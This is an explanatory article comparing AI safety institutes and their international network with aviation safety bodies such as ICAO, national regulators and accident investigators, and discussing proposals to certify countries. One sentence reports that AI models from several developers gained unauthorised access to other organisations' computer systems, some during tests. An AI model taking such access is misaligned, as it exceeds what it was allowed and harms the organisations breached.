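# International AI safety institutes and joint model testing: the comparison with aviation safety and its limits

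## AI safety institutes and the aviation bodies they are compared with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. Such bodies from nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network that meets, compares methods and publishes advice on testing. Many people want a stronger international body, and often take civil aviation as the model. For example, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944 with today's attempts to agree on how to measure AI. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, is only one of several kinds of institution that keep aircraft safe.

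### Models, evaluations and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, discussing a contract or answering chemistry questions. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. An AI agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, and that can work through long tasks without a person prompting each step.

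An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models got about half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The test measured both an ability (how much chemistry a model knows) and a behaviour (whether it declines to help).

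Test scores depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows a model's full ability. Without it, a test may understate what a determined user could get out of the same model. Testers do not always want to measure full ability, however. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* separates tests of best-case performance from tests of performance in expected everyday use, and asks evaluators to decide what they are testing for before they begin.

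Governments did little testing of AI models before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Developers tested their own models, and governments mostly had to take a company's word for what an unreleased model could do. The UK launched its institute at the summit. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) lists the institute's three original goals: to evaluate existing AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to share information with others at home and abroad. The United States formally established its own institute in February 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards.

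Public testing is useful partly because it is independent, since a company has a stake in the results of tests on its own product. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares it with car safety, where the US road safety agency runs its own crash tests and publishes the data. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Judging whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon requires knowing how weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret. The US centre therefore convenes a taskforce that includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The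 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Much of this testing happens before a model's public release, under an arrangement known as pre-deployment access. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers grant this access voluntarily. NIST's page on the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers, and its list of the centre's tasks includes no power to approve a model or stop a release. The list does include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. An institute of this kind therefore serves its government's trade and security policy as well as testing models.

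### The Network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments agreed to cooperate, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an international network of the institutes. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US institute as chair. They signed a mission statement with four aims, which Jackson lists as research, testing, guidance on how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries with less technical capacity. They also reviewed their first joint test, on an open-weight model from Meta.

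The ten members are the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, which is the only African member. France takes part both on its own and through the EU. China is not a member, although Chinese companies build some of the leading open-weight models. The US centre tests these models anyway, because anyone can download them without the developer's permission. For example, it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026.

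In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator. The British science ministry, DSIT, presented the new name as a change of focus. Its *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* discusses the science of measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI, and hardly mentions danger. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) has a different emphasis, and includes among the purposes of American participation testing practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Because one of its largest members has this aim, the network would have to change before China could join.

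In July 2026, the Network met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and run tests and keep records of them. It is intended for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. Individual members also published papers on questions the Network had left open. Canada's institute wrote on how much evaluators should disclose, Singapore's on testing whole AI systems rather than the bare model, and France's on what to test first when money and time are short. Members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

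None of these announcements mentions a treaty, a power to inspect a developer or a member state, a common budget or a permanent secretariat. This doesn't prove that the Network lacks them, but the other evidence suggests that it does. Its founding text is a mission statement, one member government coordinates it, and its guidance consists of recommendations. The pledges of more than $11 million from members and several nonprofits that accompanied the San Francisco launch were for research on AI-generated content, not for running the Network. The US centre obtains unreleased models under its own agreements with developers, which give the other nine members no right to see the models or the results.

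The Network is also separate from the United Nations. The UN has a Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 researchers, and a Global Dialogue on AI, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay, who co-led a session there, proposed linking the institutes' work with the panel's.

### Changes of name

The institutes' names have changed so often that older and newer documents can seem to describe different bodies. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed the institute's stated focus to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

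The US body began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped the word "safety" for a political reason. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes a statement in which he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. By late October 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That wording matches a late-September executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre's subject has not changed. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk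 is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that the order applies the new term to exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as AI.

Testing continued after the changes in Washington. The US centre stayed within NIST, its taskforce grew, and it renegotiated its agreements with developers. Its emphasis shifted from the risks of AI in general towards national security and competition with China. "The UK institute" and "the US centre" are the simplest names for the two bodies across these changes.

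### Who does what in aviation

ICAO brings governments together to agree on common standards. It dates from the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) and has 193 member states, an elected council of 36 states and a permanent secretariat. Expert panels draft a standard, governments negotiate until they reach consensus, and each state then writes the result into its own law. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in 19 annexes to the convention. It also audits its members' capacity to oversee aviation, including their legislation and resources, but stresses that the audits "do not cover airlines, airports or other industry operators".

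ICAO does not certify or test aircraft, and it cannot ground an airline or close airspace. In its profile for job-seekers, Impactpool's *ICAO*, the organisation says that it is not an international regulator, just as Interpol is not an international police force. When a war or a volcanic ash cloud endangers flights, the state concerned is responsible for warning others and restricting traffic. In a December 2025 statement, ICAO recalled that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. If a country breaks a standard, ICAO helps the other members discuss the matter and any sanctions they may want to impose. Finlay's description of ICAO as having replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single global framework is fair for the standards, but an airline still answers to national law and a national authority.

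That authority is the regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The European Union has pooled part of the work in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A regulator turns the international standards into detailed requirements and decides whether a design meets them. If it does, the regulator issues a type certificate, its formal finding that the design is safe under its rules. Each aircraft built to the design also needs a certificate of airworthiness. A foreign regulator usually accepts the type certificate after some checking of its own, which is called validation. *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* explains that the FAA validates EASA's certificates for European designs and EASA validates the FAA's for American ones. Several states can have duties for the same aircraft. An airliner may be designed in Brazil, registered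 in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline, so ICAO's manual on airworthiness sets out separate responsibilities for the state of design, of manufacture, of registry and of the operator.

Accident investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch in the United Kingdom, are separate from regulators because a regulator's own mistake may be among the causes of a crash. They try to find out why an accident happened so that it does not happen again, and they leave blame and punishment to others. The country where the aircraft came down usually leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may send representatives. Investigators cannot change the rules, but they send recommendations to regulators and manufacturers.

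The manufacturer, such as Boeing or Airbus, designs the aircraft and must prove that it is safe. The manufacturer does most of the analysis and testing and presents the evidence to the regulator, which closes its examination only when the evidence satisfies it. After the sale, the manufacturer must still report dangerous defects found in service and design the repairs.

### The two sets side by side

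| Aviation body | Its task | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, standards | Brings 193 states to agree on common standards | The Network | A treaty, a secretariat, most of the world's states |
| ICAO, audits | Checks how well each state oversees aviation | None | The whole function |
| National regulator | Makes binding rules, certifies designs and aircraft | AI safety institutes, in part | A certificate that a model needs before release |
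| Accident investigator | Finds the causes of accidents | None with this as its sole task | A standing body with access to the evidence |
| Manufacturer | Designs the product and proves it safe to the regulator | AI developer | A general duty to convince an authority before release |

AI safety institutes are only loosely comparable to aviation regulators. An aviation regulator leaves most of the testing to the manufacturer, but no aircraft can enter service without its approval. An AI safety institute runs many tests with its own staff but cannot block a model's release, so it resembles an independent test laboratory more than the FAA. The EU comes closest to having a regulator, because its AI Act is binding law. The Associated Press reports that the US government has largely trusted the industry to police itself.

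Proposals already exist to fill some of the aviation roles that have no AI counterpart. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing such systems during development and testing, and keep a register of serious security incidents. Its standard-setting would resemble ICAO's work. The register would give investigators a starting point, but someone would still have to investigate the incidents.

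## The argument from aviation's safety record

The case for modelling AI oversight on civil aviation begins with how safe flying has become. Supporters usually make it in a sentence or two, but the full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Flying was dangerous and became very safe.
2. Shared standards, audits and open investigation of accidents did much of this.
3. AI resembles aviation in the features that let those institutions work.
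4. Similar institutions would therefore make AI safer.

### Who makes the argument

Supporters start from aviation's safety record but make different proposals. Finlay credits ICAO with "contributing to a dramatic decline in accident rates" and concludes that countries should build a shared scientific basis for AI policy, but she doesn't call for a copy of ICAO.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, bases her argument on public trust more than on accident rates. In a LinkedIn post of 17 September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she described the many standards behind a safe flight. She wrote that without them neither passengers nor crew would board and civil aviation would never have grown, and that AI will need "similar set-ups" in time. This version of the argument appeals to governments that fear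 slowing AI down, because it treats safety rules as a condition of growth. Six weeks later her prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a narrower proposal. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he pointed to aviation's study of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and suggested that interested countries try out a shared system for reporting AI incidents.

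Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law at the National University of Singapore, comes closer to asking for an ICAO for AI. In *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, published in The Straits Times, he says a UN-sponsored treaty and agency "akin to ICAO" could come in time. But he thinks the United States and China have to develop the safeguards first, and that any attempt without them is bound to fail.

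The fullest version of this argument is *Look to the Skies*, an essay Regroup Playbook published in November 2026. According to the essay, ICAO's common rules gave the industry the confidence to invest in new aircraft and drove accident rates to historic lows. Its proposed "ICAO for AI" would keep safety rules apart from commercial competition, as governments did for aviation in 1944. All countries would work on the technical rules together and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions.

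In their chapter on ICAO in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz are more restrained. They count safety as ICAO's greatest success, but stress that ICAO depends on its member states for enforcement. When the Boeing 737 MAX proved dangerous, individual states had to ground it. Outside safety, they find ICAO much weaker. States negotiate air routes in pairs, the United States imposes its own passenger screening, and the EU drew up its own emissions scheme when it lost patience with ICAO's progress. ICAO's record is therefore evidence about cooperation on safety, but not much evidence about cooperation on trade or security.

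### How safe flying has become

ICAO and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, both publish global accident figures every year, but they count accidents differently. The figures in ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes heavier than 5,700 kg. IATA's figures also include some unscheduled flights, but they leave out accidents that killed nobody and did only limited damage (IATA, 2026).

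| Figures for 2025 | ICAO | IATA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 38 million | 38.7 million |
| Accidents | 85 (2.2 per million flights) | 51 (1.32 per million flights) |
| Fatal accidents | 4 (0.11 per million flights) | 8 (0.21 per million flights) |
| Deaths | 387 | 394 (on board only) |

IATA's damage threshold helps explain its lower accident total. It also covers a wider range of flights, which may explain why it counts more fatal accidents. By either count, fewer than one flight in four million had a fatal accident.

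Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year is weak evidence of a trend. ICAO (2025) counted 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose to 387. Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of those deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June.

Safety has clearly improved over longer periods. IATA reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went back further and measured deaths per boarding, so a passenger who changes planes counts twice. According to ScienceAlert, they found one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. By this measure, flying was about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than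 in 1968–1977. MIT News says safety has doubled each decade.

Safety has not improved equally in every country. By IATA's count, African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, compared with 0.18 for North Asian airlines. Still, the claim that flying became very safe is well supported.

### What made flying safer

Aviation technology changed greatly while the institutions were growing. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines, radar let controllers follow traffic in cloud and darkness, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Automation helped too. For example, flight-envelope protection software keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, pitch and bank, whatever the pilot does with the controls. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, it has helped to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91% compared with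 the previous generation of jets.

This figure comes from a manufacturer describing its own selling point. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* reports that Airbus jets made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025. Newer jets also differ from older ones in ways other than this software. Even so, such a large fall in one of the deadliest kinds of accident makes it hard to give institutions all the credit.

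It is equally hard to credit technology alone, because institutions helped to produce and spread it. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, describes early pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear. Investigators found the cause, and the industry then installed warning systems. Heffernan and Schwartz list ICAO standards for flight data recorders and collision-warning systems. Without the inquiries and standards, such devices might have come later or reached fewer aircraft.

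The timing of the improvement is a reason to doubt that ICAO alone deserves much of the credit. ICAO began work in 1947, but in 1968–1977 the risk of death was still about 39 times what it is now. Most of the improvement that Barnett and Reig Torra measured came when ICAO was already decades old. ICAO's methods may have needed that long to take effect, or other changes may have mattered more.

Comparisons between countries are more informative. Airlines around the world fly the same models of Boeing and Airbus jets, so large differences in safety between countries must have causes besides aircraft design. In Barnett's slides for NEXTOR (2019), an American aviation research consortium, the risk of death per boarding in 2008–2015 was 1 in 20 million in rich countries, 1 in 7 million in a middle group and 1 in 1 million in the least developed. Part of the gap could come from the greater use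 of propeller aircraft in poorer countries. But in IATA's figures for jets alone, African airlines still averaged 5.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, against 0.98 worldwide. The African rate is imprecise because it is based on only about three accidents a year. Weak oversight could explain the difference, but so could short runways, old aircraft or a lack of money for maintenance.

Airlines on the register of IATA's audit programme also had a lower accident rate in 2025, at 0.98 per million flights compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But a well-run airline is more likely to seek an audit and to pass it, so the audit may identify safe airlines without making them safer. IATA is also an industry body that audits companies, while ICAO audits states.

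In the late 1990s the FAA aimed to cut the death rate on scheduled American flights by 80% by 2007. Barnett's slides show that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell by 95%, from one in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to one in 56.1 million in 2007–2015. Higgins gives much of the credit to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group that airlines, unions and government agencies formed in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety, shared their data and looked for dangerous trends before they led to crashes. US airlines were also buying newer aircraft in those years, so these figures don't isolate the group's effect. If Higgins is right, though, the best institution for AI companies to copy may be a national one with industry members.

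A better study would compare accident rates at airlines that fly the same aircraft model, in the same years, under regulators of different quality. ICAO scores how well states oversee aviation, so researchers could check whether a state's accident rate falls after its score rises, while allowing for changes in its fleet, airports and income. They could also look at airlines that replaced their aircraft while oversight stayed the same. If accidents fell as much at those airlines as in states whose scores rose, technology would explain more of the improvement in safety.

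Open investigation is less universal than the argument suggests. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and some of its neighbours) and 67% in North Asia, yet North Asia has a far lower accident rate. The share of reports a country completes is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Investigations are still useful, even to countries that did not carry them out, because a report on a crash in one country can lead to repairs on the same type of aircraft everywhere.

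The evidence makes it likely that institutions contributed to aviation's safety gains, partly by spreading good technology. It does not show that they caused most of those gains, or that ICAO mattered more than national regulators and airlines. Finlay's word "contributing" fits this evidence better than the stronger claim in *Look to the Skies*.

### Whether AI has the features that matter

Whatever share of the credit they deserve, aviation's institutions work under particular conditions, and the comparison depends on whether AI shares them.

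One difference between aviation and AI is the leverage countries have over each other's safety oversight. ICAO cannot punish a country that neglects its standards, but other countries can. Heffernan and Schwartz describe how the FAA found in May 2021 that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not add new ones, which gave Mexico a strong commercial reason to improve its oversight. An AI developer, by contrast, can reach foreign customers over the internet, and anyone can download an open-weight model, though governments can still block a service or refuse to buy it. For the comparison to hold, a country with weak oversight of AI would have to lose access to something it values.

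Authorities also need comparable tests and trust in one another. In their aviation safety agreement, the United States and the EU declare their standards and procedures "sufficiently compatible" for each to accept the other's approvals. AI has not reached this point. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, another Singaporean minister, called for more consistency in what countries measure. Trust may be harder to build than common tests. Dennis Yap, who runs the Singaporean start-up AI Seer, proposes his country as a neutral place for checking AI because both the US and China find it credible. The two would have little need for such a place if they accepted each other's checks.

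Aircraft tend to fail in familiar ways. The five kinds of accident that ICAO concentrates on, which include mid-air collision and loss of control, accounted for more than half of fatal accidents in 2025. Engineers who understand one such accident can often prevent the next. In The Independent Singapore's *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take*, a commenter on Teo's post objects that aircraft operate within clearly defined engineering limits, while an AI system's behaviour can change with its training, its setting and the people who use it. The objection is reasonable, especially for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance. But some AI failures already recur across companies, and a common standard could address those. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised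 access to other organisations' computer systems, in several cases during tests.

Society can learn from accidents only if it survives them. According to Higgins, about 185,000 people have died in more than 89,000 civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. Each accident was limited in scale and left evidence for investigators to study. The worst outcomes that AI researchers fear would leave no such opportunity, which is why Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, urges governments to build a safety system before a catastrophe happens. Near misses can provide some of the same lessons if companies report them. Aviation encourages such reports by separating the search for causes from blame.

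Aviation authorities can also stop operations. *Look to the Skies* opens with a nationwide ground stop that the FAA ordered in November 2026 when bad data disrupted radar and radio links. The more than 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely over four hours. The essay credits fallback mechanisms and standing procedures that took over when the data became unreliable. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers if it notices a problem in time, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from every computer that holds a copy.

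All of this depends on a shared interest in safety. Airlines and governments both lose when an aircraft crashes, and Alan Tan says that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety. He finds much less agreement about how far to prioritise safety in AI. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because China might overtake the United States, and China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition". Still, more than 30 countries have backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should remain under human control. But safety and rivalry are harder to separate in AI than in aviation. A test of how well a model can break into computers measures both a danger and a military advantage, so a government may want to keep the results secret.

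Even if AI had all these features, similar institutions might take too long to make it safer. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, expects AI to make the journey much faster than aviation did because "we already know what the destination looks like", namely independent and internationally trusted proof of safety. Knowing the destination saves some time, but it does not provide the tests or the trust between governments. Aviation had both and still took about a decade each time it halved the risk.

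### Nuclear, financial and research bodies as models

Many researchers look to nuclear governance instead. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. The comparison appeals because both technologies can bring large benefits and harm whole societies, and both invite rivalry between great powers. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would inspect AI systems and could restrict their deployment, powers that ICAO lacks.

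*Look to the Skies* rejects the IAEA as a model because the agency polices scarce physical materials and large industrial plants, while AI is software that people can copy and change. Hatz lists similar objections, including the leading role of private companies and disagreement about the risks. Supporters reply that advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which are physical goods whose supply chain governments can control. Controlling chips would help regulate the training of new models, but not copies of models that developers have already released.

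The choice depends partly on which danger seems most urgent. Aviation safety aims to prevent accidents that nobody wants, while nuclear agreements deal with states that may deliberately build something dangerous because they fear that a rival will. Alan Tan draws on both, and cites the Cold War talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of rivals who began talking before they agreed on much else. A government worried mainly about a race between the US and China would find little in ICAO's safety work that could restrain such a race.

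Yap notes that Singapore's financial regulator matches duties to risk, treating a neighbourhood money-transfer shop differently from a bank. AI rules could likewise place the heaviest duties, such as independent tests before release, on large companies and fewer on small ones. Yap adds that aviation rules also vary with risk, so a radio-controlled plane doesn't have to follow the rules for an Airbus A380.

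Finlay also admires CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of countries choosing shared scientific infrastructure over competition. CERN could be a model for joint research on AI safety, but it is not a regulator. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Those rules would suit research on how to measure AI well, but they would be a very poor fit for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

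Other authors don't choose a single institution as a model. In their foreword to the Microsoft report, Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton conclude that which institution fits best matters less than which functions AI needs. ICAO sets standards, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change builds scientific consensus, and the Financial Stability Board watches for risks to the world's financial system. Microsoft sells AI and has a stake in how governments oversee it, but the idea has support elsewhere. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) draw on multilateral bodies from several fields in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, although they want the United Nations at the centre. Julia Morse, who wrote the Microsoft report's chapter on the history of global governance, thinks countries could create one body to assess risks, another to set standards and deal with security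 threats, and a third to spread the technology. In that case, aviation could be a good model for reporting incidents even if it were a poor one for certifying products.

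## Certifying countries rather than products

The most developed aviation-style proposal for AI would certify countries rather than products. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check whether a country has adequate rules for AI and can enforce them, which the paper calls jurisdictional certification. Each country's own regulator would oversee its companies and models. A certified country could trade freely in AI with the other members, while an uncertified one would lose customers and supplies of advanced chips.

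The twelve authors, two of them from Microsoft, modelled the IAIO on ICAO, on the International Maritime Organization, which does similar work for shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. Their scheme covers civilian AI, which is everything except systems a state builds for its armed forces, intelligence services or similar purposes. They leave out military AI because arms control is slow and often fails, and they don't want it to delay rules for companies.

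### How the scheme would work

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators, in consultation with companies and academics. The standards would set out what a country must require of its AI industry. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set, built on three kinds of licence:

- A licence for each frontier model that takes more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train (a one followed by 24 zeros). Before building the model, the developer would tell the regulator about the training method, the data and the hardware. The developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
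- A licence for each company that trains models above a certain amount of computing. The company would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed earlier rules.
- A licence for each data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

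The numbers are examples. The IAIO would have to adjust the thresholds over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

To certify a country, the IAIO would examine whether the country has written the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. Enforcement is harder to judge than legislation. The proposed method for judging it draws on FATF, which reviews a country's laws but also rates the country on 11 outcomes those laws should produce. For AI, an assessor might ask whether the regulator has ever refused a licence, or how it would discover an unreported data centre.

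Small or poor countries may lack the staff for such work. At a country's request, the IAIO could monitor companies there directly and leave legal penalties to the national authorities. This would spare the country the cost of building its own technical agency, and other governments might trust the results more.

Certifying countries also helps to protect secrets. Anyone who examines a frontier model thoroughly may learn how its developer built it, and governments with leading AI companies would not want an international staff to learn this. The IAIO would examine national regulators, which would in turn examine the companies. The protection is incomplete, because people who set standards also need technical knowledge. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO would have to lower its licensing threshold, but a government that explained why might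 reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving its technical reasons, though they concede that this may be less persuasive.

The certificate would matter because of participating countries' trade laws, which would allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain held one. If a company used AI to develop any other product, that AI would also have to come from a certified country. Participating countries could also withhold specialised chips and AI models from uncertified ones. A country would need a certificate to receive chips but could still be refused them, since governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

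A country that bans trade with an offender loses business itself, so every country has a reason to leave the bans to others. Under the proposal, after some lead time, countries would have to adopt the bans to be certified. Each member's law would then cut off an uncertified country by default, and governments would have to spend political effort to prevent it. This goes further than ICAO, whose members may refuse foreign airlines but don't have to.

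Certifying countries also makes the scheme more fragile. If one very large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading AI with it or weaken their rules. Trager and colleagues accept that such an exit could start a cascade that ends the strong version of the agreement. Still, they have some evidence for using trade to enforce it. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

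The design assumes that the leading AI countries already have regulators to certify. The 2023 proposal predicted that national licensing regimes, or something close to them, would emerge in the coming years. The US centre still issues no licences, so the United States would fail the three-licence standard, and the IAIO would have no American licensing authority to assess.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Trager, Ho and one other person co-wrote both papers. The organisation would set international standards and help countries apply them, and it might also monitor compliance, alone or with industry groups. Its models are ICAO, FATF and the nuclear agency IAEA. Ho and colleagues list persuading countries to take part among the main difficulties, and don't settle how to do it. The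 IAIO's trade bans are one answer. Ho and colleagues mention a gentler option, which they call more speculative, in which countries might join in return for access to advanced AI and its benefits. That could matter to a poor country with no AI industry, which would have few AI exports to lose under a ban.

### How countries check one another in aviation

ICAO members must conform to its standards unless they notify it of a difference. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a country can do this if it finds compliance impracticable or prefers a different rule, and it remains a member in good standing. Standards are specifications that ICAO considers necessary for safe or regular air navigation, while recommended practices are those it considers only desirable.

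Article 33 limits that freedom by obliging countries to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them match or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. If a country's requirements fall short, others may refuse its aircraft or crews. Trager and colleagues point out that China has written the same condition for recognition into its civil aviation law.

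Other countries need a way to find out whose oversight is weak. ICAO has run a mandatory audit programme since 1999. Its auditors ask questions about eight elements of a country's oversight. Five cover foundations such as legislation and qualified staff, and three cover the authority's practical work of licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. The country's score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

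A country's percentage score can hide one dangerous gap among many minor ones. ICAO therefore has a separate warning, the Significant Safety Concern, for a country that appears unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. ICAO can also demand information between audits. It publishes the scores, along with any Significant Safety Concern that a country does not resolve quickly.

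ICAO also organises help. When its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan led to a Significant Safety Concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern, but the EU kept the ban it had imposed on all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006.

The EU could do so because it makes its own judgement, as the FAA does. The FAA has rated foreign countries since 1992, several years before ICAO's audits became mandatory. It puts a country in Category 1 if the country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards for licensing crews, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy, and in Category 2 if not. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission compiles it with help from national experts, and can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies.

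| Assessment | What it judges | Result | Effect on airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | A country's oversight of aviation | Percentage score, plus a warning for serious concerns | None directly |
| FAA rating | A country's oversight of its airlines | Category 1 or Category 2 | In Category 2, no new services to the United States |
| EU list | Individual airlines, or all airlines from one country | Full ban or restrictions | No flights to the EU, or only with certain aircraft |

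Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can bar a non-compliant country's airlines from operating in the United States. Category 2 usually has a milder effect, freezing services at their existing level, as it did in Mexico's case. The FAA also supervises those flights more closely, and American airlines can't sell seats on them under their own flight numbers.

Thailand's experience shows how these assessments interact. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its aviation department certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea were blocking new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a Significant Safety Concern in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. Thai Airways had closed its last American route in October, so there was no existing service to freeze, but the downgrade prevented Thai airlines from starting any.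 Also in December, the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline.

Thailand replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority and required its international airlines to recertify. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The FAA restored Category 1 only in April 2025, seven and a half years later and more than nine years after the downgrade.

ICAO supplied information, and Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU each decided how to respond. ICAO itself grounded no Thai aircraft and closed no routes. A government can also act without an audit. After an airliner from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped all its flights to and from that Egyptian airport.

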